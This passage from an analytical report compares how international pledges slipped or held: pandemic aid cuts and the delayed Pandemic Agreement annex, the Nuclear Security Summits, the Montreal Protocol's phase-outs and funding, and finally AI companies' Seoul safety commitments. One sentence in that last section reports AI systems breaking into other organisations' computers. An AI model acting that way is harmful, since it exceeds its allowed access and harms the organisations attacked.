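The OECD projects that total aid from the main donor governments will fall by another 6.9 per cent in 2026 (*The latest 2026 ODA projections*, 2026). The health category that faces by far the largest cut in dollars is population and reproductive health, which includes HIV. Declining interest in COVID-19 would not explain why the largest cut falls there.

The OECD expects health aid to fall by 46.6 per cent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and by 53.5 per cent in Uganda, although both countries have an active Ebola outbreak. These projections are even harder to reconcile with the attention explanation. They are based on donors' existing plans and may miss later emergency money, but that money pays for fighting the outbreak rather than for the services that might have detected it. In the poorest countries, outside sources provide almost 80 per cent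 of funding for pandemic preparedness and response, so governments there can replace little of what they lose.

However, the OECD expects health to have the deepest cut of any sector, with direct aid from governments falling by 29 to 46 per cent between 2024 and 2026. This may be because health programmes relied so much on American money, or because health had fewer defenders once the pandemic was over. Governments still had a choice, since eight donor countries increased their total aid in 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts*.

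A better test would compare funding for preparedness with the same donors' funding for other health programmes in the same years. If both fell by the same proportion, a general cut in aid would be enough to explain the decline. If preparedness funding fell further, especially in countries whose donors had kept their aid budgets steady, the explanation based on attention would be much stronger.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

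In December 2021, with COVID-19 still spreading, WHO's members decided to negotiate a new treaty on pandemics. The talks were due to end at the World Health Assembly of May 2024 (Pan American Health Organization, 2023), but the members missed this negotiating deadline. According to WHO, the same assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations that define a "pandemic emergency" and create a committee to help carry out the regulations.

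The assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, a year late. It could do so only because members postponed the most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. Members then missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex too. Infobae's *La OMS destaca "avances" en las negociaciones para el sistema de acceso* (2026) explains that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, so the word "signed" in the headline of KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) is misleading.

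The dispute is mostly between richer and poorer countries. When Chinese scientists put the genome of the COVID-19 virus in a public database in January 2020, companies could start on vaccines at once. Richer countries and drug manufacturers want to keep that speed. Poorer countries shared data and then waited for vaccines while rich countries bought several times what they needed, so they want guarantees of vaccines, drugs and tests in return for what they share. Some propose a closed database whose users would have to register and sign contracts with WHO. Such a contract might require a company to supply part of its output to WHO at a reduced price.

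A poorer country has the most bargaining power before it shares a sample, so it has good reason to hold out for firm terms. At the eighth round of talks, in September 2026, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. A week later, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the UN General Assembly that further delay would seriously harm every country in the next pandemic. Both positions are defensible, and closer public attention would not remove the conflict of interests.

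Meanwhile, the United States is making new health agreements, many of them with African countries, that tie funding to strict requirements to share pathogens, according to Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*. The first group of agreements offers about half the funding the same countries received in 2024. Kenya's is on hold over data privacy concerns. If enough countries accept such terms separately, they will have less to bargain with in Geneva.

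The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex, though its chairs reported significant progress on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Members now promise to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly, three years after the original deadline for the whole agreement. They have three more sessions before then, in January, February and March.

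## The Nuclear Security Summits and what followed them

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama announced an international effort to "secure all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within four years" (quoted in *Improving Nuclear Security*, 2021). The concern was that terrorists who stole enough highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium might be able to build a crude nuclear bomb. National leaders promised action at four summits between 2010 and 2016, and at the third, governments declared the goal met. Since the last summit, only two more countries have given up all their weapons-usable material, and the group of officials meant to continue the work has gone dormant.

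The summits are the closest older parallel to the AI summits that began in 2023, since both involved leaders' meetings and voluntary pledges. The four-year goal was aspirational, so it has no slippage ratio.

### Four summits and two kinds of pledge

The figures below come from the official Nuclear Security Summit website, the Arms Control Association's *States Make New Nuclear Security Pledges*, and a review by Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summit*.

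| Summit | Countries | What they brought or agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | 60 national pledges |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | About 100 new national pledges, 13 joint ones |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | 14 joint pledges, more than half of them updates |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | About 50 | Action plans for existing international bodies |

For the first summit, the American hosts encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action that the country would take or had recently completed. Canada, Chile and Ukraine promised to get rid of HEU. Mexico promised to convert a research reactor to low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. Other countries offered to ratify treaties, open training centres or give money to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that advises governments on protecting nuclear sites.

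Joint pledges, called *gift baskets*, first appeared at the Seoul summit. Any country could propose one, and only a few others needed to sign. The smallest had three signatories and the largest 35. Summit communiqués required every participant's consent, and officials spent months negotiating the wording, so gift baskets let willing countries go further without waiting for the rest. They also suited an American administration that could not count on Congress to support new treaties.

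Some gift baskets were precise, such as a set of technical projects for making medical isotopes without HEU. Others mostly described work already under way. In the White House's *2012 Nuclear Security Summit Deliverable* (2012), for example, the members of the Global Partnership, which had helped pay for destroying Russia's chemical weapons, declared their support for the summit's goal and listed what they had contributed.

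At the Seoul summit, leaders encouraged one another to announce, by the end of 2013, steps to minimise the use of highly enriched uranium. A country could meet that deadline by making an announcement, without removing any uranium.

### Did governments meet the four-year goal?

The four-year deadline set in the Prague speech fell in April 2013. Leaders repeated the four-year goal in their communiqué of April 2010, which would put the deadline in April 2014. Governments declared success at The Hague in March 2014, about a year after the first deadline and shortly before the second.

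They also declared success on a narrower task than the one originally promised, which was to secure "all vulnerable" material. Nobody had defined "vulnerable". According to Cann and colleagues, the claim of success covered weapons-usable material in civilian programmes but not military stocks.

The number of countries holding weapons-usable material is a firmer measure. The 2014 figure is from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation that scores countries on nuclear security. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported it in *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security*. The latest figure is from The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

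| Date | Countries with weapons-usable material |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 32 |
| January 2014 | 25 |
| End of 2015 | 24 |
| Early 2026 | 22 |

The number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell by seven in about four years, by one in the next two years and by two in the decade after that. NTI listed Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam as having eliminated or greatly reduced their stocks since 2012. Other sources count more countries. Cann and colleagues report that 12 became free of highly enriched uranium during the summit years, and *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that 15 eliminated their civilian stocks. The counts probably differ because their definitions do, since a country can give up its civilian stock and keep a military one, and some counts ignore very small amounts.

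Ukraine is the best example of what a removal can achieve. It promised in 2010 to give up all its HEU by 2012. The uranium was gone before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so no army or armed group could steal it during the war.

Countries recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of HEU and plutonium during the summit years. That is enough for many bombs but a tiny part of a world stock of hundreds of tonnes. Russia alone has produced about 4,000 kilograms of new weapons-usable material since 2023, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권*, which draws on NTI's latest index. The risk per kilogram differs, however, because a university research reactor is usually much easier to rob than a military plant. Removing small civilian stocks was therefore a sensible place to start.

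Improvements to guards, alarms and staff vetting are harder to verify than a shipment of uranium, because governments keep the details secret. More than a dozen countries set up training and research centres, and many tightened their rules, partly in response to the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011. But the Harvard report *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty* (Bunn, Roth and Tobey, 2019) described serious weaknesses at nuclear sites around the world five years after governments had declared the goal met. Many sites lacked thorough protection against theft by their own employees, and some did not regularly test their defences. Taken literally, the goal of securing all vulnerable material within four years had still not been met after ten.

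### Who counted the pledges

The summits had no formal system for reporting whether a country had kept its promises. While preparing for the Seoul summit, officials proposed a standard reporting form, and governments rejected it. Some objected to any reporting on pledges that were not legally binding. Even so, more than 90 per cent of participants published voluntary progress reports in both 2012 and 2014. The reports varied in quality, but they were a real change, because governments had previously disclosed very little about how they protected nuclear material.

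Two American non-governmental organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, used these reports, press releases and news coverage to count the pledges that countries had fulfilled. Their results for the 2010 pledges were:

| Report | Share fulfilled | As of |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | About 60% | One year after the summit |
| March 2012 | About 80% | Just before the Seoul summit |
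| March 2016 | More than 90% | The Seoul summit, in retrospect |

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation relayed the first count, and *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit* (Davenport, 2012) gave the second. The second and third counts describe almost the same moment, so progress between them cannot explain the rise from 80 to over 90 per cent. Governments may have disclosed more completed pledges in the reports they brought to Seoul, or the organisations may have changed their method. The number of pledges also changed, from "over 50" in 2011 to 60 in the 2016 review.

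Even the lowest of these figures is impressive next to the record on mine clearance. But each country chose its own pledge and could offer something it had already done. Downs and colleagues would say that such high percentages mostly show that governments know what they can deliver. The percentages also give equal weight to a conference and the removal of a country's last HEU.

The Ukrainian and Mexican pledges are better evidence, because they required governments to give something up or rebuild it. Cann and colleagues report that countries sped up their plans to return uranium, including plans that were years old, so that leaders would have something to announce. An approaching summit could therefore act as a deadline even though no treaty set one.

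### A treaty amendment that took eleven years

The summits' most durable legal result came from the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which predates them. The convention originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. In 2005 its parties adopted an amendment that also requires countries to protect material they use or store at home and to make sabotage a crime. The amendment could not take effect until enough parties had ratified it.

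Only 18 of the participating countries had ratified the 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material before the first summit. Another 26 ratified it between 2010 and early 2016, many after promising to at a summit, and it entered into force later in 2016. The amendment had no deadline, but eleven years is a long time to bring into force rules that countries had already negotiated. The promises probably shortened the wait, since leaders who would meet again in two years had a reason to get the amendment through parliament.

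Ratification has slowed since. The amendment gained only five new parties in the two years to June 2025, and 47 countries still had not ratified it in September 2026, according to NTI (2026). The amendment is the only international agreement that requires physical protection of nuclear sites, but it has no means of enforcement. Its parties will hold their second review conference in April 2027, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 3*.

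### The contact group and other successors

A week before the final summit, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) warned that regular pledging could disappear when the leaders stopped meeting. To prepare for this, the participants wrote action plans for the IAEA and other existing bodies, and created the Nuclear Security Contact Group so that senior officials could continue the work without the leaders.

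Neither arrangement worked well. In January 2019, Bunn and colleagues judged that the action plans had "led to little action" and that no existing forum had filled the gap. Neakrase writes that the contact group struggled to keep senior officials involved and went dormant during the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2025, Laura Holgate called the group "moribund" in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*. She had helped to organise the summits as a White House official, so she had no obvious reason to understate their lasting results.

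The contact group is weaker than the summits because officials attend it instead of national leaders. A president who is about to meet 50 other leaders can order a reluctant ministry to finish a shipment or draft a law, but an official usually cannot.

The IAEA's own conferences did somewhat better at first, with more ministers attending in 2020 than before. But attendance fell in 2024, when governments failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration. More than 70 countries instead supported a statement by the conference's co-presidents.

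Eleven of the joint pledges remain as IAEA information circulars, which any member state can endorse. Only the one on insider threats gained new countries in the five years to 2025. Even so, Neakrase counts three that still lead to practical work: the United States and Belgium lead on insider threats, Britain on transport and Norway on reducing HEU. In each case, one or two governments have taken responsibility for the subject, which seems to matter more than how many countries signed. Governments have not entirely stopped making joint pledges, and they launched two new joint statements at the 2024 conference.

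Public reporting also declined. In NTI's 2023 index, only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had reported publicly on their nuclear security in the previous two years, according to Holgate. Scores for reporting fell in 16 countries and rose in five. The 47 are a different group from the summit participants, but their reporting rate was far below the summits' rate of above 90 per cent.

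### Russia leaves, and then the United States

Russia holds more weapons-usable material than any other country, and together with the United States it holds 79 per cent of the world total. It attended the first three summits but did not attend the fourth and last, after relations with the United States collapsed over Ukraine. Exchange Monitor's *New Report Calls for ‘Fully Equal’ Format for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Efforts* describes a Harvard warning that ending joint work could undo earlier improvements, particularly as Russia had cut its federal budget by 10 per cent twice in a row. By 2019 Russia was arguing that security at its nuclear sites was its own business.

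One joint forum, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, lasted longer. The two countries founded it in 2006, and it had grown to 89 members by the time it paused after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Romania started a replacement. It has 63 members, not including Russia, China or India, according to a second page by NTI (2026).

NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points in 2023, the first such fall since NTI's index began. In the 2026 edition, Russia's score fell by seven points to 47 out of 100, and the American score fell by ten points to 66, the largest drop NTI has recorded for any country.

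NTI names the weakened independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, as the biggest reason for the fall in the American score, so the fall should not be treated as a delayed effect of the summits' end. President Donald Trump had ordered an overhaul of the commission to make nuclear power easier to build. By 2026 the United States had also suspended international cooperation. Ten years after the last summit, NTI identifies 12 countries that continue to improve their own security and help others.

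### What happened to the money

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, runs most of the American programmes for preventing nuclear theft. Funding for these programmes was under pressure well before the summits ended. In *Cutting Too Deep*, published in the year of the Hague summit, Bunn, Roth and Tobey (2014) objected to cuts proposed by the Obama administration, which had started the summits.

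The decline continued under Trump. Bunn and colleagues reported in 2019 that funding had been falling for years under both presidents, and that some programmes were at their lowest level since they began in the 1990s. For the 2019 fiscal year the agency proposed a cut of $115 million, or 26 per cent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Commitment to Preventing Nuclear Terrorism Waning* (2018), which implies a reduction from about $440 million to about $330 million. Congress can give an agency more or less than it requests. By June 2025 American budgets for international work on nuclear security were in what Holgate called "a nosedive", as the second Trump administration cut programmes and staff across the government.

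Most of the IAEA's nuclear security work depends on its Nuclear Security Fund. The agency plans this work four years at a time, with one plan for 2022–2025 and the next for 2026–2029, but voluntary contributions finance the fund. According to The Foreign Service Journal, leaders' pledges steadily increased the agency's nuclear security funding during the summit years. Holgate reports that the fund's resources and number of donors are now shrinking.

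The agency has also been doing less. In 2024 it sent three teams to review countries' nuclear security, down from five or six a year before the pandemic, and it was struggling to provide all the courses planned for its new training centre near Vienna. The drop in review missions may not reflect a lack of money, since the agency sends one only when a government invites it. But new training centres often offer too few courses when donors are keen to pay for construction and nobody has promised to cover the running costs.

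### Did the end of the summits cause the cuts?

The end of the summits in 2016 cannot have started the decline in American funding, because the administration proposed cuts while it was still preparing for the final summit. A president can evidently keep a subject at the top of the diplomatic agenda while his own budget officials reduce the money for it. The end of the summits may still have removed an obstacle to further cuts.

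Some of the decline reflected success. Once a country has shipped out its last HEU, nobody needs to pay to remove or guard material there. Holgate accepts that attention faded partly because the summits and earlier programmes had permanently removed many risks. The remaining countries are also harder cases, including all the states with nuclear weapons, which will not give up their material to meet a pledge. The number of countries clearing their stocks would therefore have fallen even with annual summits. Clearances had already slowed to one in the two years before the last summit, which supports this.

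But the finished work does not account for all of the cuts. Guards still need wages, cameras wear out, and thieves learn to use drones and attack computers. Officials in the first Trump administration said the planned funding was enough for their existing plans. Bunn and colleagues replied that the plans were too limited. Both statements can be true, since a government that drops its harder projects needs less money. The Harvard researchers were not neutral, because one of them, William Tobey, had run the American programme from 2006 to 2009, but the security weaknesses they described are a good reason to think useful work remained.

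Russia's withdrawal is another explanation. The United States had spent heavily on security at Russian sites, and when Russia closed them to American experts, managers could not continue that work, whatever their budget. The threat may also have seemed less urgent. In 2019 Bunn and colleagues themselves judged the danger of nuclear terrorism somewhat lower than two years before, largely because al-Qaeda and Islamic State had suffered many defeats.

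Fading attention is a more plausible explanation for the decline in the IAEA's fund, whose income rose with the summit pledges and later shrank. But the pandemic and the war in Ukraine happened in between and may also have contributed. Holgate notes that COVID-19 diverted money and staff from nuclear security to biological threats, so the surge of interest in epidemics described in the previous section may have reduced another safety programme's budget. She also reports that one former summit host has said its focus on nuclear security is over.

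A year-by-year comparison of spending on removals and maintenance would help show whether funding fell because the work was finished. Completed work would be a good explanation if only removal budgets had fallen, but cuts to maintenance at sites that still hold HEU would be much harder to justify. Some kinds of progress continued after 2016. According to NTI, the number of countries requiring joint exercises between a nuclear site's guards and outside responders grew in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and stalled only after 2023.

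## Phasing out ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. Governments have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the protocol. They moved the phase-out deadlines earlier several times, whereas the deadlines for mine clearance and chemical weapons destruction moved later.

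### Cuts in stages

The protocol entered into force in January 1989. It limits each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so governments can calculate both from factory and customs records. The limits tighten in steps, each a percentage below a baseline. For CFCs, the baseline is 1986 for developed countries and the average of 1995 to 1997 for developing countries, which have a grace period of ten years or more. The main CFC limits ended up as follows:

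| Limit | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50% cut | – | 2005 |
| 75% cut | 1994 | – |
| 85% cut | – | 2007 |
| Complete phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

The 1987 text only required developed countries to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline up to the start of 1996. Counting from 1989, when the protocol took effect, a developed country that met the new deadline took seven years instead of the eleven agreed in London, a slippage ratio of about 0.6. Small exemptions continued, mostly for asthma inhalers. China stopped producing CFCs, except for inhalers, in 2007, more than two years before its deadline.

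The parties also brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products and damage ozone less. In 2007 they moved the deadline for developing countries from 2040 to 2030. Those countries must cut HCFCs by 97.5 per cent by January 2030 and may use the remainder until 2040, mainly to service old cooling equipment, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

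The newest limits cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Almost all parties met their first HFC targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). But some of these early targets are easy. The developing countries' baseline includes 65 per cent of their earlier HCFC baseline, which leaves room for growth. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel also found Chinese and Indian HFC production already well below the limits due in 2028 and 2029. Downs and colleagues' warning about undemanding treaties applies to these early results, but much less to the complete phase-out of CFCs.

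### Changing a date without a new treaty

The parties could bring dates forward quickly because the protocol has a procedure called *adjustment*. It works like this:

1. Panels of experts report on the state of the ozone layer and on which uses of a chemical have workable replacements.
2. A party proposes a new limit or date, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the annual meeting.
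3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones.
4. Six months after the UN formally notifies governments, the new date binds every party, including any that opposed it.

No parliament has to ratify an adjustment, whereas the nuclear security amendment described in the previous section took eleven years to enter into force because it needed ratifications.

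Adjustment works only for chemicals the protocol already covers. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Ten years after governments adopted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

The procedure is useful because the technical panels include engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, who can tell governments whether a refrigerator factory could switch to substitutes in three years or would need ten. The parties could agree to modest cuts in 1987 and require larger ones after learning what was possible.

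### Reports, trade limits and action plans

Each party must report its production, imports and exports within nine months of the end of each year. Chayes and Chayes noted that only about half the parties had fully met this requirement after four years. Reporting later became almost universal, partly because the protocol's fund pays for a small ozone office in most developing countries. The official who fills in the form usually also runs the import licences, and so has the power to limit imports.

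Trade rules gave governments a reason to join. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to those countries. The rules also covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside would lose suppliers and export customers unless it could show that it was following the limits anyway. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics, joined in 1992.

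When a party exceeds a limit, the secretariat asks for an explanation and refers the case to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties. A country can also report itself. The committee works out a plan with the government that sets a maximum tonnage for each coming year and includes measures such as import quotas. The full meeting of the parties then adopts the plan as a decision, and the committee checks the country's data against it each year. If the country fails again, the parties can issue a caution or suspend its privileges under the protocol, including access to trade and funding. In November 2025 the parties adopted nine decisions from the committee, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on environmental talks.

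Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it said that it could not stop using CFCs by January 1996 because its economy had collapsed. The parties restricted its exports, required it to report data regularly, and tied foreign aid to a schedule for closing its plants. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, almost five years late, but only about one year after the original deadline, which the parties had set in 1990. Measured against that original deadline, its ratio of actual to planned time is 1.1, compared with 2.0 for destroying its chemical weapons.

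This plan resembles the one that OPCW members required in 2011 from states that were late in destroying their chemical weapons, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol could also offer aid and threaten trade restrictions. The case fits both sides of the compliance debate, since Russia plainly lacked money and also faced a penalty for doing nothing.

### How the Multilateral Fund pays

Developing countries had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer, and China and India had declined to join the protocol without financial help. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed *incremental costs* of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching away from a controlled chemical.

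If a refrigerator factory needs $1.2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the new process will save it $200,000, the incremental cost is $1 million. If a company from a developed country owns a quarter of the factory, the fund pays $750,000. For larger programmes, the fund signs an agreement with the government and releases the money in instalments as consumption falls. A government that exceeds its consumption limits can lose funding. In HCFC plans, agencies must hold back 10 per cent of the refrigeration servicing money until the final year.

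Developed countries pay assessed contributions based on the UN's scale of assessment, which reflects their ability to pay, and no country pays more than 22 per cent. The scale sets each country's share of the total, which the parties negotiate every three years after the technical panel has estimated what developing countries need.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel gives the results up to 2026, and the Ozone Secretariat gives the latest round. Figures are in millions of dollars, before inflation:

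| Period | New contributions | Carried over, with interest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240 | – | 240 |
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 1997–1999 | 466 | 74 | 540 |
| 2000–2002 | 440 | 36 | 476 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2006–2008 | 400 | 70 | 470 |
| 2009–2011 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2015–2017 | 438 | 70 | 508 |
| 2018–2020 | 500 | 40 | 540 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
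| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

The Multilateral Fund itself lists $160 million for the first period. The difference matches the $80 million that donors had agreed to add if China and India joined, and both had joined by 1992.

For three decades, new contributions stayed between $400 million and $530 million per funding round. A manager in 1996 could therefore plan on a similar amount in 1999, which no charity clearing mines in Afghanistan could do. Adjusted for US consumer price inflation, however, new contributions in 2021–2023 were worth only a little over half as much as in 1994–1996. The work had also changed by then, because CFCs had been phased out.

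By December 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries. That amount is about a tenth of what the United States spent on destroying its chemical weapons.

### The 2026 round

IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* described the funding round agreed in 2023 as the largest ever. The total rose by 79 per cent, but new contributions rose by only 11 per cent. The rest of the total was money left from earlier years, including $246 million from 2018–2020 that the parties had set aside for use after 2023.

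In November 2026 the parties agreed in Kigali on $695 million for 2027–2029. The new contributions of $360 million are the lowest since the first round and almost a third below the previous round's. After inflation, they are worth less than 40 per cent of the 1994–1996 contributions. According to allAfrica, the panel's final estimate of developing countries' needs was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the agreed amount covers between 41 and 57 per cent. The same report noted concern before the meeting that pressure on national budgets would make a large package difficult.

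In a more detailed estimate from May 2026, the panel put the cost of finishing the HCFC phase-out at $451 million to $573 million, and the cost of ozone offices and other standing work at $129 million. If governments paid for these in full, at most $115 million would remain for HFCs, for which the lowest estimate was $702 million. The shortfall is therefore likely to affect HFCs, whose phase-out could be delayed even if the older HCFC phase-out finishes close to schedule.

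The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, but many delegates thought it too small, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The fund still had $335 million unspent, about a third of its 2024–2026 budget, which supports the secretariat's view. Since the fund can't spend its money quickly, it isn't clear that it needs more immediately. The panel had also shown that part of the HFC work could wait, though this would raise needs in 2030–2032. Whether the smaller sum causes missed deadlines will therefore depend on the next round, when donors will have less carried-over money to count towards the total.

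### Methyl bromide and critical-use exemptions

Farmers use methyl bromide, a gas, to kill worms, fungi and weeds in soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The parties first agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2010, then in 1997 moved the date up to 2005. They also allowed *critical-use exemptions* after that date for growers who had no workable alternative and would otherwise suffer serious disruption.

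A government had to apply for each use, show that it was looking for alternatives, and give a quantity. A technical committee reviewed the request, and the parties approved a tonnage, usually for one year. For 2005 they approved about 16,000 tonnes across all developed countries, after a dispute that required a special meeting in March 2004. The United States received well over half. Its approved amounts then fell every year, as figures from its Environmental Protection Agency show:

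| Year | Approved for the United States, tonnes | Share of its 1991 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2% |
| 2015 | 377 | 1.5% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The United States used critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide for 12 years and requested none for 2017. Its slippage ratio is about 1.5 against the original phase-out date of 2010, or 2.1 against the 2005 date. Australia kept a small exemption for strawberry plants into the 2020s.

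American growers had enough money and technical knowledge, but they feared losing sales to competitors in Mexico, which had until 2015 to switch because it was a developing country. Some alternatives also cost more or worked less well. Critics could fairly say that the exemption rewarded farmers who had been slow to switch.

Even so, the exemption controlled the delay better than the open-ended extensions did for mine clearance. Each exemption allowed only a fixed tonnage, and the government had to justify it again for the next period. The parties could see the exempted tonnage falling long before the exemptions ended.

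The protocol's exemption for methyl bromide used to fumigate traded goods against pests is a much larger gap and has no end date. This use amounts to roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, and countries can report excellent compliance while it continues because the protocol does not limit it.

### The CFC-11 emissions of the 2010s

Annual reports are accurate only if governments know what their factories do. After 2010, countries reported almost no production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking it, but emissions should have declined as these products wore out.

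In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka at NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, and concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 again. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies. Staff at 18 of them said their companies used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well.

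Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan provided stronger evidence. A team led by Matthew Rigby reported in 2019 that emissions from eastern China had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year, accounting for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The team could not locate the source of the rest, because few stations measured air from other parts of the world. China inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their earlier level.

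The episode showed a weakness in the protocol's own reporting system, which missed several years of illegal production. Once the production was exposed, though, the correction was fast and needed no new deadline or treaty. China had a clear obligation whose deadline had already passed, so nobody had to argue about whether the production was allowed.

Governments have been slower to close the gap in monitoring. By 2025 they had selected ten possible locations for new stations. But at Kigali in 2026 they could not agree on how to run the stations, because potential host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data. They also failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade, such as having the secretariat report on sales through online marketplaces. Measurements show more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for. The parties responded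 by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily.

### Did cheap substitutes explain the success?

A sceptic could argue that the CFC phase-out owed little to the treaty's design. A few dozen companies made the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits from 1986 and could expect to sell the replacements. The United States expected to save far more from fewer skin cancers than switching would cost, so it had reason to act even if other countries did not. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs in the late 1980s by more than the protocol then required, as they would if they were following their own interests.

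The parties have generally allowed more time where a replacement was missing. Airlines still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because they lack an effective alternative, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). After 2030, developing countries will still be able to use small quantities of HCFCs to make rocket engines and treat burns.

However, companies developed substitutes partly because of the deadlines. A company has little reason to develop a more expensive chemical if its rivals can keep selling the old one. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed once it expected limits. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history by the political scientist Edward Parson, describes how engineers on the technical panels found replacements faster than anyone had predicted,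 which let governments tighten the schedule, and how the tighter schedule made further research worthwhile.

Some Chinese foam factories went back to CFC-11 after it was banned because it cost less than the legal substitutes, so having substitutes was not enough to end its use. Having few producers didn't guarantee a quick phase-out either. Only a handful of companies made methyl bromide, but the thousands of farmers who depended on it delayed its end by more than a decade.

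The objection is weakest for developing countries. In the late 1980s, China and India were expanding their production of ozone-depleting substances as more people could afford refrigerators. The first cuts in rich countries could easily have moved the industry there, and the protocol's grace period on its own would have allowed it. China agreed to join in 1991 and India in 1992, once the fund existed and the trade limits were approaching. Substitutes made the switch affordable for donors, but without the fund, most of the cost would have fallen on countries that had refused to pay it.

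## Company safety commitments from the AI summits

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks from their most capable AI models by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nine did so on time, one finished half a year late, and the other six had not published a framework by December 2025. The promise was voluntary, so the Paris date was only a target. Anthropic, one of the nine, has since dropped the most demanding pledge in its framework. Companies made new promises in September 2026, after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

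### What the companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The companies that signed agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France, according to the text in ETO AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

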